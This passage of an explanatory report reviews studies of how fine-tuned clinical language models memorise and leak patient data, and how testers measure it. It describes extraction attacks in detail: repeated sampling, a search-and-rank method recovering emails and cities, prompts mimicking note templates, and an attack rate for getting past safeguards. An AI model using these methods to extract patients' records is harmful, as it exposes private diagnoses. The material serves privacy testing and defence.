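With $p = 0.001$ and 1,000 queries, this is $1 - 0.999^{1000}$, or 63%. The version of Agnes's sentence that appears once in 15,000 samples has a 6% chance of appearing in 1,000 queries and nearly a 50% chance in 10,000. A tester who can read token probabilities can skip these queries and calculate $p$ by multiplying the probabilities from a single pass. Hayes and colleagues checked this shortcut by sampling 1,000 continuations for each of 250 passages, and the results agreed.

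The formula assumes that somebody enters the same prompt every time, so ten thousand clinicians summarising other patients' notes do not count as attempts to extract Agnes's note.

Repeated sampling can greatly change the result of a test. Greedy decoding extracted 1.3% of 10,000 emails from the training data of Pythia 2.8B, while unlimited sampling could extract up to 9.0%. For Pythia 12B, the figures were 3.1% and 16.1%. The method also changed which of two similar models looked safer, as Pythia 1B leaked more than GPT-Neo 1.3B under greedy decoding but less under repeated sampling.

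Greedy decoding can also overstate what an ordinary user would see, because a passage can be improbable as a whole even if it contains the top-ranked token at every step. When Hayes and colleagues counted only emails that an attacker would have a 99.9% chance of obtaining, they needed more than 169 queries per email to match the greedy rate for Pythia 2.8B.

With enough attempts, a model might produce a passage it has never seen. To check how often this happens, the researchers ran the same test on emails from outside the training data. With 500,000 queries, 0.3% of those emails had a 90% chance of appearing, compared with 4.4% of the training emails. The unseen emails came from a spam-filtering dataset and the training emails from the company Enron, so the two groups may also have differed in how predictable they were.

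Some researchers set a minimum probability before they call a passage extractable. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes 0.001 as a very conservative minimum when the model samples from its top 40 tokens. This minimum helps researchers avoid mistaking lucky guesses for memorisation in long passages, but it doesn't work as a safety limit for patient data. Agnes's sentence has a probability of only 0.00007, yet a persistent attacker could still extract it. The minimum is also too low for a short secret such as a common drug, because a model could easily reach 0.001 by guessing.

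### Ten thousand inpatient records

Li and colleagues ran a true-prefix test at Yale on models they had fine-tuned to suggest diagnoses. The training data was 10,000 inpatient records, each pairing the patient's illness history and laboratory results with a list of diagnoses. The researchers entered the beginning of a record, had the model generate 500 tokens with greedy decoding, and counted a match if any 30 consecutive tokens were identical to the original.

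With a 50-token prompt, Llama-3-8B-Instruct matched 2.3% of records after fine-tuning and none before. With a 500-token prompt, it matched 28.2% after and 7.2% before. The model had never seen these records before fine-tuning, and probably matched 7.2% of them because clinical notes contain so much standard wording. Most of the 28.2% appears to come from fine-tuning, but a tester who reported that figure without the 7.2% baseline would overstate the leak.

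The researchers also searched 10,000 outputs of the fine-tuned model for protected health information. They used an automated detector, then checked each item it found against the patient's notes. They confirmed 3,192 instances: 2,212 dates or ages, 901 names and 79 locations. The names included those of clinicians.

It is hard to tell how many of the 3,192 the model had memorised. An item found in the patient's notes could also have been in the prompt, and notes often begin with the patient's age. The main text gives no base-model count for comparison, although the match rates show how much that control can matter. The figure is good evidence that the outputs contained real identifiers, but weaker evidence that fine-tuning put them there.

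The researchers also read 200 outputs, chosen at random from those that overlapped noticeably with the original record, and found 128 more pieces of potentially sensitive information. They classed 30 as protected health information that the detector had missed, but 23 of these were only the patient's gender, which HIPAA's de-identification rule does not list as an identifier. The other 98 were mostly details that can be sensitive without naming anyone, including 19 mentions of substance use or similar history, 34 of family members and 36 of test findings or treatment. The sample included only outputs that resembled the records, so 128 in 200 is not the rate for all outputs.

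Stopping training when diagnostic accuracy peaked would have limited memorisation in Med-Llama-3-8B, a version of Llama 3 already adapted to medicine, but would not have prevented it. The match rate had risen substantially by the third or fourth pass over the data, while the model was still improving on records it had not seen. Accuracy peaked at the seventh pass, when the match rate was 7.5%. By the tenth, accuracy had fallen and the match rate had reached 11.6%.

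A hospital that continues pretraining a model on raw notes before fine-tuning it also has to test whether the model reproduces those notes. Me-LLaMA-13B, whose continued pretraining included de-identified intensive-care notes, matched 15.3% of them from 50-token prompts, compared with 0.1% for a smaller Llama 2 control model. Later fine-tuning may not erase such text. When Meditron-7B, another medical model, was given 500-token prompts, 87% of the clinical guideline passages it reproduced either before or after fine-tuning appeared at both stages.

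### Names that appear only in the input

When a medical summary leaves out a patient's name that appears in the transcript, the name is in the training input but not in the text the model learns to write. Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, tested whether models can leak such names, using 26,306 discharge summaries from the orthopaedics department of a Munich university hospital. They fine-tuned models to write the follow-up plan from the rest of the document, after masking every identifier they had detected in the plans.

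Their test used the 50 tokens before a name. In an easier version, they also supplied the name's first letter. A name with a small spelling difference still counted as a leak. A third measure counted an output as a match if it contained any person's name from the dataset, including the names of doctors and other patients. The table gives the number of matches before and after fine-tuning, with greedy decoding.

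| Model | Correct name | Correct name, first letter given | Any name in the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1 → 1 | 25 → 91 | 1,940 → 1,604 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6 → 6 | 40 → 57 | 945 → 4,803 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13 → 8 | 83 → 48 | 1,781 → 5,469 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 4 → 3 | 16 → 21 | 1,406 → 1,539 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 12 → 19 | 38 → 24 | 1,234 → 499 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 51 → 40 | 90 → 70 | 1,183 → 1,437 |
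| Qwen 3 1.7B | 3 → 7 | 15 → 47 | 3,272 → 9,185 |

Fine-tuning made no clear difference on the strictest measure. The seven models together produced 90 correct names before fine-tuning and 84 after. The largest rise in the second column, from 25 to 91, is less dramatic than it looks because both counts covered only 15 different names, and four other training runs with the same model gave between 29 and 36 matches.

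The third measure rose sharply in three models, but it is hard to interpret. Base models that had not been trained on the hospital's data scored between 945 and 3,272, presumably because many of the names are common in Germany. In Llama 3.1 8B, matches tripled while the number of different names fell from 1,002 to 310. The model was repeating a smaller set of names, which may have included those of hospital staff.

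The low counts don't prove that the models stored nothing. Fine-tuning raised the probability that Llama 3.2 1B gave to the correct names, so an attacker who samples many times might get more of them. It also taught the model to write placeholders instead of names, and in the test the model produced about two and a half times as many placeholders as the base model did. Some names may therefore be missing from the output because the model learned to mask them.

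Across all identifier types, Szep and colleagues found that matches from Llama 3.2 1B fell from 2,148 to 1,378, out of about 231,000 identifiers. Postcodes accounted for most of the drop, falling from 775 to 30. The 775 matches involved only 19 different postcodes, and the researchers attribute the drop to the model no longer defaulting to generic guesses.

A tester who subtracts the base model's total from the fine-tuned model's would therefore find a negative leak. Fine-tuning can both remove lucky guesses and add memorised details, and the two effects can cancel out. It is safer to compare the models item by item and investigate everything that only the fine-tuned model gets right.

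### Details in the text the model learns to write

The risk may be greater when private details appear in the training answers. Furukawa and Oprea (2026) point out in *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* that standard fine-tuning trains the model to predict only the answer, so details in the answer influence the model directly and details in the input only indirectly. Some training software also makes the model predict the input, so a hospital should check whether its own does.

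The dataset combined real medical questions from Reddit, invented identities for the people in them, and further requests, such as drafting an email to a doctor. Some answers contained a birth date or email address that the user had not supplied in the conversation. The model could get these right only by memorising them, as in Schwarzschild and colleagues' experiment with hidden codes.

The attack searches for many complete answers and then ranks them. To rank possible cities, for example, it compares each city's log-probability after a prompt about the target person with its log-probability after a general prompt such as "The city is". A large city may be a likely answer for anyone, so it ranks highly only if the details about this person make it more likely.

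The attack targeted a fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, and the attacker had each person's record with the private details removed. In 50 guesses, the attack found the right city for 22.6% of people, compared with 8.0% for the base model. It found the right email address for 20.8%, up from 9.0%, and birth date for 2.6%, up from zero. With five guesses, it found 3.3% of cities and 7.4% of email addresses. A list of 50 possible email addresses may still be useful to an attacker, because there are ways to check which one is real.

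In a direct comparison, the search method found the right city in 23.5% of attempts, compared with 16.5% for beam search (which keeps only the most probable partial answers at each step) and 9.1% for ordinary sampling. A tester using only ordinary sampling would have underestimated the leak by more than half.

Larger models also learned more about these people. Given a short description of a person's symptoms and five guesses at their email address, a 3-billion-parameter model recovered the address 0.6 percentage points less often after fine-tuning than before. The 7-billion model recovered it 4.8 points more often, and a 14-billion model 13.8 points more often. Szep and colleagues did not find this pattern, but they tested names in the input and trained small LoRA add-ons. Either difference could explain the disagreement.

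Models fine-tuned through a vendor's interface can also leak personal data. Furukawa and Oprea fine-tuned Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash this way and adapted their attack to the limited token probabilities the interface provides. Given only names, they recovered the email addresses of 13.2% of people within 50 guesses per person, compared with 5.5% before fine-tuning.

LoRA settings can also affect leakage. Savine (2024), in *AI Safety*, fine-tuned LLaMA-2 on reports of drug side effects and tested it with membership inference and by entering the first half of each text. The model memorised more when LoRA adapted the value and output matrices, which determine what information passes from one word to another, than when it adapted the query and key matrices, which determine which words the model attends to. Memorisation also increased with LoRA's rank, the number that sets the size of the add-on,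 but levelled off at higher ranks. In tests by Szep and colleagues, raising the rank from 8 to 64 left the total number of names extracted unchanged, but the number of different names rose from 17 to 23.

Asan Medical Center, a hospital in Seoul, reports higher figures from a study in the journal *NEJM AI*. Attacks to get sensitive information past a model's safety measures succeeded up to 80.8% of the time, and the model had up to a 21.8% chance of exposing original data. Both figures are maximums, and the hospital's announcement doesn't compare them with a base model, so they indicate the risk under the worst conditions tested, not the risk for a typical medical model.

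### Comparing four remedies

Szep and colleagues also compared four ways to reduce leakage:

- **Differential privacy** adds noise during fine-tuning, here with epsilon set to 6.
- **Unlearning** trains the finished model to give lower probabilities to a list of sensitive names. The names in the leakage test were not on the list.
- **Regularisation** applies a similar penalty during fine-tuning.
- **Preference training** shows the finished model pairs of passages and trains it to prefer the one with identifiers masked.

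The table compares three of them with ordinary fine-tuning. The task score measures how closely the model's follow-up plan resembles the real one, with 1 as the maximum. The 1B results after fine-tuning are averages over three to five runs, and the 8B results come from single runs.

| Training | Task score, 1B | Correct names, first letter given, 1B | Any name, 1B | Task score, 8B | Correct names, first letter given, 8B | Any name, 8B |
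|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.52 | 25 | 1,940 | 0.40 | 83 | 1,781 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.72 | 46 | 1,562 | 0.74 | 48 | 5,469 |
| Differential privacy | 0.70 | 27 | 327 | 0.72 | 50 | 1,177 |
| Unlearning | 0.70 | 29 | 1,631 | 0.64 | 51 | 1,195 |
| Preference training | 0.72 | 31 | 1,343 | 0.70 | 3 | 18 |

In the 1B model, differential privacy reduced the number of correct names by about 40%, to 27. The base model got 25 right without seeing any hospital data, so differential privacy removed nearly all of the increase from fine-tuning. Szep and colleagues say the reduction leaves much room for improvement, but no privacy method can remove the base model's correct guesses unless it also changes what the model learned before fine-tuning.

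The result depended on how the researchers tested. When they sampled 32 continuations per prompt in a single run, without giving the first letter, the 1B model trained with differential privacy produced 91 correct names, compared with 71 after ordinary fine-tuning. The count was 43 after unlearning and 42 after preference training. A hospital that tested only with greedy decoding might choose a different remedy from one that sampled repeatedly.

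Preference training looks most effective in the 8B model, where correct names fell to 3. But the base model produced 83, so the training must also have suppressed names the model could guess. It may have taught the model to avoid writing names after this kind of prompt, without removing what it had stored about patients. A test on the 1B model also gives some reason for caution, because preference training made little difference when the researchers put the same prefix inside a request to recover the original text. The version with preference training produced 45,124 matches with names in the dataset, compared with 46,186 after ordinary fine-tuning. The base model produced 45,637, so most of these matches were probably guesses.

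Regularisation failed badly in its one run on the discharge summaries. Given the first letter, the 1B model produced 6,841 correct names, though only 142 were distinct. Combining differential privacy with preference training didn't help much either. It kept most of the benefit of differential privacy under greedy decoding but lost the benefit of preference training under repeated sampling.

A hospital can also remove identifiers before training. Furukawa and Oprea tried this with Presidio, an open-source tool from Microsoft. Presidio missed nearly half of the location mentions and masked some medication quantities as if they were birth dates. After training on the scrubbed text, the model also wrote placeholders in its answers. In medical tasks that needed private details, only 64.3% of its answers were free of placeholders, compared with 100% without scrubbing. In a medical summary, a placeholder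 instead of a date or dose could be dangerous.

### Does repetition make a record easier to extract?

Noor and colleagues found that the same planted records became much easier to extract as the number of copies rose. Hayes and colleagues found that Pythia leaked real phone numbers more often when they appeared more often in its training data. But Szep and colleagues found that how often a name appeared in the discharge summaries explained only 24% of the variation in how often Llama 3.2 1B produced it.

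These results can all be right because Noor and colleagues varied the number of copies of the same text, whereas Szep and colleagues compared different names, which also differed in where they appeared. Names and other identifiers in document headers were among the most frequent, yet the model memorised them only when the researchers raised the learning rate about tenfold.

Suppose the chief physician's name appears in 4,000 headers and the model never produces it. The name of one patient, Agnes, appears in the body of 40 notes and the model produces it three times. Another patient's name appears in the body of 10 notes and the model produces it once. Between the two patients, the name repeated more often leaks more, but including the chief physician hides this pattern. Position in the note confounds the comparison because it affects leakage and is also linked to frequency, so comparing names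 by frequency alone mixes the two effects.

The two studies also differed in what they repeated. Each copy of a planted record has the same words before the secret, so every copy trains the model to follow those words with the secret, whereas a real name follows different words in different notes. Szep and colleagues also gave the model the first letter and counted a name whenever it appeared in the output, whichever note the prompt came from. The model could therefore match a common surname many times by guessing alone.

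The 24% figure also describes how widely the results scatter around a straight line, not how steep the line is. The line rises by 0.047 extractions per occurrence, so a name that appears 100 more times would be extracted about five more times on average. Because of the confounding, that slope isn't a reliable estimate of the effect of repetition either.

Furukawa and Oprea found no consistent link between repetition and leakage, but the details they tested each appeared fewer than ten times. Noor and colleagues' results at five copies varied widely between models, so a link would be easy to miss at such low counts.

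Removing duplicate notes should therefore lower the risk, but a hospital can't judge whether a patient's details are safe by how often they appear. It should run extraction tests on both rare and common details from different parts of the record. To separate the effects of position and repetition in its own model, it can plant some invented names in headers and others in the body of notes, varying the number of copies over the same range in both places.

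## How much an attacker must already know

An extraction test that starts from the first 50 tokens of Agnes Thorburn's note assumes the attacker already has part of the note, which few people do. A neighbour may know her age and her old job, her pharmacist knows which drugs she takes, and anyone who picks up her appointment letter knows when she saw which doctor. A model might reveal nothing to the neighbour and most of her chart to the person with the letter, so a leak rate is hard to interpret unless the tester states what the attacker already knew.

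The prompt can also contain most of the answer. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* reports this for general-purpose models completing phone numbers from public web pages. When the largest model completed a number correctly, the prompt already contained about 85% of it on average, compared with 18% when the model failed. Many of the correct answers followed a fax number that differed by only a digit or two.

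*Protecting Patient Privacy in Clinical Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Stempfle and colleagues, 2026) rates a leak by how little a user needs to know about a patient to trigger it and how identifying the revealed information is. In one invented scenario with no attacker, a clinician writing a discharge note types "Follow up with cardiology, Dr." and the model completes the line with a different patient's name and appointment. Since almost any clinician could type those words, the researchers would want broader testing and tighter access for such a leak than for one that needs information found only inside a clinic.

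### Six levels of knowledge

The most detailed test of this kind comes from Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026), in *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*. They continued pretraining Qwen3.5-9B, a nine-billion-parameter model, on 378,035 notes from 26,948 patients at 192 small family practices in the United States. The notes still contained names and dates. Every patient had at least one of six sensitive diagnoses or events on record: depression, anxiety, bipolar disorder, post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), abortion or HIV.

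The researchers gave the model facts about a patient and had it write a clinical note. They measured how much of the note matched the patient's real notes in runs of at least 30 tokens, and recorded whether it disclosed the sensitive diagnosis. To avoid revealing the diagnosis in the prompt, they removed drugs that treat it from the medication lists and left out patients whose note fragment mentioned it.

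The table shows how well the model's notes separated patients with a diagnosis from patients without it, for people in the training data.

| What the attacker knows | Who might know it | Average AUROC, six diagnoses | Abortion | HIV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age, gender, marital status, job, number of children | An acquaintance | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Those facts and the patient's name | An acquaintance | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
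| Those facts, the name and some medications | A pharmacist, carer or relative | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Appointment details: name, date of birth, last visit date, clinician, practice | Billing staff, or anyone who sees a reminder | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| Appointment details and the reason for the visit | Someone with a piece of the note | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Appointment details, the reason and the history of the present illness | Someone with a larger piece | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.75 |

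Copying rose even more steeply. On average, 4.8% of a generated note matched the patient's real notes when the attacker had only public facts, compared with 85.6% when the attacker had the largest piece of the latest note. The biggest jump came with the appointment details, which contain no medical information. With those alone, 95.9% of generated notes included at least one copied passage. Those notes drew on an average of 2.8 different notes from the patient's history, so an attacker with one appointment letter could retrieve text from visits years earlier.

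Part of that jump may come from the form of the prompt. At the three lower levels, the researchers listed the facts and added the words "patient note:". They gave the appointment details in the layout of the practices' own notes, so the prompt was much like the openings of the notes in the training data. Someone holding a reminder letter would have to know or guess that layout.

Furukawa and Oprea found that a fine-tuned model can leak much more to an attacker who knows how the training data is laid out. When their attacker knew only a person's name, fine-tuning raised the share of home cities found within 50 guesses from 11.1% to 15.7%. When the attacker also knew the subject and format of the training data, but nothing more about the person, the share rose from 7.6% to 22.3%. An attacker who had the person's whole record with the private details removed did about as well. A hospital should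 therefore assume that an attacker knows its note template, which all staff and many patients have seen.

### Telling memory from a good guess

A model can guess a diagnosis from a patient's age, sex and medications without remembering anyone. Ronaghi and colleagues separated guessing from memory with a matched comparison, which they repeated for each diagnosis. For HIV, it went as follows:

1. They took patients with HIV whose notes were in the training data and matched them to patients with HIV whose notes were not. The matching used age, sex and number of notes.
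2. Within the trained and untrained groups, they matched the patients with HIV to similar patients without it. This made four groups of 100.
3. They gave the model the same kinds of facts about all 400 patients and had it write a note for each.
4. An LLM judge recorded whether each note attributed HIV to the patient, and a person reviewed the verdicts that rested only on symptoms.
5. They calculated one AUROC for the trained patients and another for the untrained patients, then subtracted the second from the first.

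Patients who were not in the training data serve the same purpose as the reference records in a canary test, so if the model's answers are only guesses, the difference between the two groups of patients should be near zero.

With public facts, the average difference in AUROC between patients in the training data and other patients was 0.000 across the six diagnoses. Adding the name brought it to 0.020, and adding medications to 0.024. With appointment details it was 0.223, and the average AUROC for patients outside the training data was only about 0.52, close to chance. For HIV, the difference was 0.32, and the model did no better than chance on patients outside the training data. For abortion, the difference was 0.29, and the model could reach an AUROC of about 0.62 without having seen the patient's notes.

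The comparison also prevents a false alarm. When the attacker had a name and some medications, the AUROC for HIV was 0.67, but the small average difference at that level of knowledge suggests that most of this result came from inference based on the other drugs on the list. A tester who looked only at trained patients might report it as a leak.

The matching was uneven only for HIV, where the sex ratio differed noticeably between patients in the training data and patients outside it. HIV also showed the largest effect of training. But each AUROC compares patients with and without HIV within one of these groups, and those patients were well matched on sex, so the imbalance is unlikely to explain the 0.32 difference in AUROC.

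### From an AUROC to a number of patients

The AUROC covers only the generated notes that affirmed or denied the diagnosis. For abortion, 76 of 200 notes did so when the attacker had appointment details. The reported figures work out to 58 correct disclosures and one false one, among about 100 patients in the training data with an abortion on record. For HIV, they work out to 31 correct disclosures and no false ones, among about 91 patients. An attacker with an appointment letter would therefore have learned of the abortion in more than half of cases and of HIV in about a third. For depression, the AUROC was only 0.58, and the confidence interval included chance.

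In that test, the model was right every time it attributed HIV to a patient from its training data. However, nearly half of the training patients tested had HIV, compared with 0.9% in the training data as a whole. Suppose a model discloses HIV for a third of the patients who have it and wrongly attributes it to 1% of those who don't. If half the patients had HIV, 97% of its disclosures would be true, but only 23% would be if 0.9% had it. The study included about 109 training patients without HIV, too few to rule out a 1% error rate. Somebody trying names at random might therefore get mostly false alarms, while a relative who already suspects the diagnosis could treat the same output as near-confirmation. Testers should count such suspicions as part of what an attacker knows, and report the share of disclosures that would be true at the condition's rate among the hospital's own patients.

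### Copied text that reveals nothing

Ronaghi and colleagues found that when the attacker had appointment details, 36% of the copied tokens were template text. To identify this text, they first assigned each copied passage to a section of the note, using a list of 73 section headings. They then wrote six search rules for standard wording, such as section headings, lines beginning "negative for", stamps recording who last reviewed a section, and references such as "see HPI" (history of present illness). They counted any text the rules did not catch as potentially revealing.

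A hand check confirmed the rules' labels for all 100 template passages and 94 of 100 revealing ones, so the true template share may be slightly above 36%. The template share varied widely by section. In the review of systems, where doctors list symptoms the patient doesn't have, about 87.5% of copied tokens were template text. Copied text from the histories of present and past illness was mostly revealing.

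The researchers also searched the whole training set for each copied passage and found that 45% appeared in more than one patient's notes and 4.9% in the notes of more than 8,000 patients. General text has the same problem. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) re-examines strings that earlier work had listed as memorised by the model Pythia 1B and finds no sensitive personal information in the representative examples.

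A tester can't safely dismiss a match using either filter. "Major depressive disorder, single episode" appears in many charts, but it discloses Agnes's diagnosis when the model writes it in a note under her name. A review stamp counts as template text even though it contains a date and a clinician's name. A tester can use the filters to decide what to read first, but should still count a shared phrase as a leak if it states something true and private about the patient in the prompt.

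Of the passages that were both revealing and unique to a patient, 37.5% appeared in several of that patient's notes, probably because clinicians copy old text into new notes. That repetition probably made the passages easier to extract, as with the planted records.

### What could change these rates

Ronaghi and colleagues tested one model on one collection of patient notes, and several of their choices probably raised the leak rates. The notes were identifiable, so the model could learn to connect a name and date of birth with a medical history. The researchers trained the model for three passes over the notes, although it predicted unseen patients' notes best after the first pass and got worse after each of the next two. A hospital that stopped training earlier might see less copying.

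They also tested the model straight after continued pretraining, without the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions. That training might make the model less likely to continue a note word for word, or more likely to answer a direct request for private information. A summary model would have had this training, so the hospital has to repeat the tests at each level on the finished model and can't just adjust the published figures downwards.

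The appointment level matters for the summary product because the software may put the patient's name, date of birth, visit date and clinician into every prompt. An ordinary request to summarise Agnes's visit for a sprained wrist would then contain the facts that worked best in the study, and the model could add her psychiatric history from old notes. A check for other people's information would miss this because all of the information would be about the right patient, but the physiotherapist who receives the summary may have no right to see that history.

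### Legitimate inference and suspicious predictions

Some clinical models work with coded records, which list diagnoses, drugs and test results in chronological order. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025) introduces six tests for these models and applies the tests to EHRMamba2, which was trained on de-identified records from a Boston hospital.

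| Test | What the tester does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory | Compares the generated record with the patient's real one | Closer with more codes in the prompt, but the best matches were mostly routine laboratory results |
| Sensitivity | Removes a sensitive diagnosis from the prompt and checks whether the model generates it | Near chance from age alone, better with more codes |
| Probing | Trains a classifier to find the diagnosis in the model's internal representation of the patient | AUROC around 0.5 |
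| Membership | Scores whether a record was in the training data | No significant separation |
| Perturbation | Changes a personal detail, such as age, and repeats the prompt | Predictions mostly stayed similar at nearby ages |
| Subgroup | Repeats the tests on easily identified patients | Two rare codes needed a closer look |

In the sensitivity test, the AUROC rose from 0.55–0.62 when the model had only the patient's age to 0.72–0.75 when it had the first 50 codes. The researchers then looked at individual patients for whom the sensitive diagnosis appeared in more than 30% of generated records. One had a very low count of CD8 cells, a type of immune cell, and the model predicted HIV, which the researchers regard as reasonable medical inference. Another was a 48-year-old with a history of falls who had gone to the emergency department and left soon afterwards. The model predicted alcohol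 abuse in 31% of this patient's records, although nothing in the prompt clearly pointed to it.

The perturbation test is meant to decide such cases. If the model predicts alcohol abuse for a 48-year-old and also for people of 46 and 50 with the same codes, it is probably using a general pattern. If the prediction disappears when the age changes by a year or two, the model may have memorised one patient's record. The researchers checked this on a toy model they had built to produce a rare code whenever a sequence began with 0 and 1. Changing the first digit reduced how often the model produced that code from 100% to about 2.4%.

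That check shows that the test works when the tester changes the detail that triggers the memory. A real model might have linked the alcohol diagnosis to the combination of falls and a quick discharge. Changing the age would then have no effect, and the test would miss the memorisation. A large change in age can also shift a prediction for sound medical reasons. The matched comparison doesn't require guessing the trigger, because it measures whether the model does better on patients it trained on. But its result applies to a group, so a tester needs something like the perturbation test to investigate one suspicious output.

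The two rare codes were for sedative dependence and a mild manic episode. Each code already belongs to the sensitive category the model then predicted, so the predictions are weak evidence of memorisation.

In *MIT scientists, including an IMES faculty member, investigate memorization risk*, Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, told Ouyang that there is "very little risk of harm" if an attacker must already know the dates and values of a dozen laboratory tests. Someone with that much of the record has little reason to attack a model, so leaks that need long prompts deserve less weight. But this reasoning doesn't cover people who properly hold one part of a record. For example, a laboratory may have ten years of a patient's blood counts and no right to know about her drinking.

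### Whether de-identified training data settles the matter

An appointment letter should help an attacker much less if the training notes had no names, birth dates or visit dates. Under HIPAA's Safe Harbor rule, a hospital can treat notes as de-identified once it has removed 18 categories of identifier and has no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify someone. In practice, software does most of the removal, and it misses some identifiers.

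*Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (Palacios, Neeley and colleagues, 2026) tested de-identification software on 100 notes from a children's cancer service in Texas. Trained annotators had marked 5,322 identifiers in the notes. Stanford's TiDE, a purpose-built system, removed 75.9% of them, though the researchers ran it without the list of known patient details it normally uses. The best language model removed 96.0%. Of the 211 identifiers it missed in one run, 61 were local, such as the hospital's initials or the name of a building. Naming those categories in the model's instructions cut the 61 to 13.

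The language models also removed 414 items that the annotators had not marked, and an expert who reviewed 49 of them judged all 49 to be real identifiers. In the ten notes with the largest disagreements, correcting the annotations raised the number of identifiers from 1,531 to 1,758. A hospital that measures its software against human annotation may therefore overestimate how clean its training data is.

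Even if a hospital removed every identifier that HIPAA's Safe Harbor method lists, its notes could still contain clues to a patient's identity. The method doesn't require removing a job or a diagnosis, so Agnes's note could still describe a 67-year-old retired ferry pilot who stopped lithium after a fall. In a small port, those details may be enough to identify her.

In *Paradox of De-identification*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how much de-identified notes still reveal about patients, using 222,949 notes from 170,283 patients of a New York hospital system. They removed identifiers with standard software and trained a small language model to predict facts about each patient from the remaining text. The model predicted sex correctly more than 99.7% of the time. For borough, the AUROC was 0.78, compared with 0.83 when the identifiers were left in and 0.59 when predicting from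 the diagnosis alone.

To find the actual person, the attacker predicts six facts (sex, borough, local income, type of insurance, and the year and month of the note), looks up everyone in a patient database who matches, and picks one at random. At best, this would find the right person an estimated 0.34% of the time, compared with 0.0091% for an attacker who always guesses the most common value. For the roughly 17,000 patients in the test, that is about 58 people instead of one or two.

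The estimate assumes an attacker with a complete patient database and labelled notes to learn from, which few outsiders have. It also multiplies the success rates for the six facts as if they were independent. The estimate could also be too low, because its attacker uses only coarse facts and picks at random, whereas a real one could search for the ferry pilot online. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) showed that a language model with internet access can identify people behind pseudonymous online profiles with high precision. The paper did not test medical notes, but its method needs only text with enough personal detail.

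These studies examine the notes themselves, and a model trained on them would leak only what it had memorised. De-identification should therefore lower the risk at the appointment level, but Ronaghi and colleagues did not test by how much. A hospital can measure this by training a model on de-identified notes and repeating the tests at the same levels of attacker knowledge, with an extra level for an attacker who knows details that de-identification leaves in the notes, such as a job, a rare diagnosis and the name of a clinic.

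The result may also matter legally. Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) point out that evidence of a model linking records to individuals could cast doubt on whether a hospital still meets Safe Harbor's "actual knowledge" condition, although how that condition applies to models is unsettled. European law is stricter about what counts as anonymous. Records in which codes replace names generally remain personal data, and a model's output may be personal data even if it contains no name.

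## Checking medical summaries for other people's information

Extraction tests measure what someone can get out of a model by deliberately trying to extract information. A hospital also needs to know how often another person's information appears in the summaries clinicians routinely request. It can audit a sample of these summaries by looking for the source of every fact and working out how any fact without a proper source got there.

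### Tracing each fact to its source

The audit checks each fact separately because one sentence can draw on several sources. In "Mr Pryce, 58, has high blood pressure and stopped lithium after a fall", the age and blood pressure may come from his own chart and the drug history from Agnes Thorburn's. A checker that grades the whole sentence might pass it because half of it is right.

*VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) automated this kind of check. It uses a language model to split a summary into simple statements, retrieves the most relevant facts from the patient's notes for each one, and uses an LLM judge to label the statement Supported, Not Supported or Not Addressed. One summary attributed a patient's intubation to worsening septic shock, but the nursing notes recorded that it was for a procedure, so the judge labelled the statement Not Supported. The summary also mentioned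 vomiting, which the judge labelled Not Addressed because the retrieved notes didn't mention it.

The way the system splits the text affects how much of it can be checked. When the researchers split clinicians' own summaries into sentences, 19.8% of the pieces were too vague or incomplete to check, or were instructions rather than statements. The figure was 0.4% when a language model rewrote the text as single claims.

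Three clinicians labelled each of 13,290 statements. They agreed on 88.5% of the single claims from machine-written summaries, and the system matched their settled verdict up to 92.7% of the time. But where at least one clinician had chosen Not Supported, agreement was about a third. Part of that drop comes from selecting statements that a clinician had doubted, but those are also the statements a leak audit is meant to find.

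VeriFact searches only the patient's own notes, so it can show that a fact is missing from the chart but not who the fact is about. It would also accept anything in the chart, so if staff have misfiled a page of Agnes's notes in Mr Pryce's chart, it would label the lithium Supported. An auditor therefore has to check the name, date of birth and record number on the source page, as well as which chart the page is in.

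Most facts that an auditor can't trace to the patient's notes are not leaks. Dua, Wolff and colleagues (2026), in *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization*, split physicians' discharge summaries for 200 hospital admissions into 33,522 facts and found support in the earlier notes for only 18.8%. The rest may reflect conversations with patients, plans made at discharge and conclusions that nobody had written down before. Two older models, which had only the earlier notes to work from, had support for 65.4% and 63.5% of their facts. The models' unsupported facts can't have come from bedside conversations, but not all of them were invented. A fact counted as supported only if one passage supported all of it, so a correct conclusion drawn from two notes counted as unsupported.

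The 18.8% also matters for training because, on these figures, a hospital that fine-tunes a model to write discharge summaries from earlier notes would be training it to produce many facts that aren't in its input. Schwarzschild and colleagues showed in their experiment with hidden codes that a model can get such facts right only by memorising them. Summaries of a single consultation probably contain fewer such facts, because most of what the clinician writes is in the transcript. The hospital can run the same count on its own training pairs before training.

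### Leaked, fetched or invented

*Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (Yesil Science, 2026) summarises an August 2026 medRxiv preprint in which Bodanki, Capone and colleagues tested Epic IP Insights, a summary tool built into the electronic records of a seven-hospital system. An automated detector split 671 summaries into 40,452 units of content and flagged 11.79% as invented. That is about seven per summary, which gives a rough idea of how many unsupported facts an audit has to sort.

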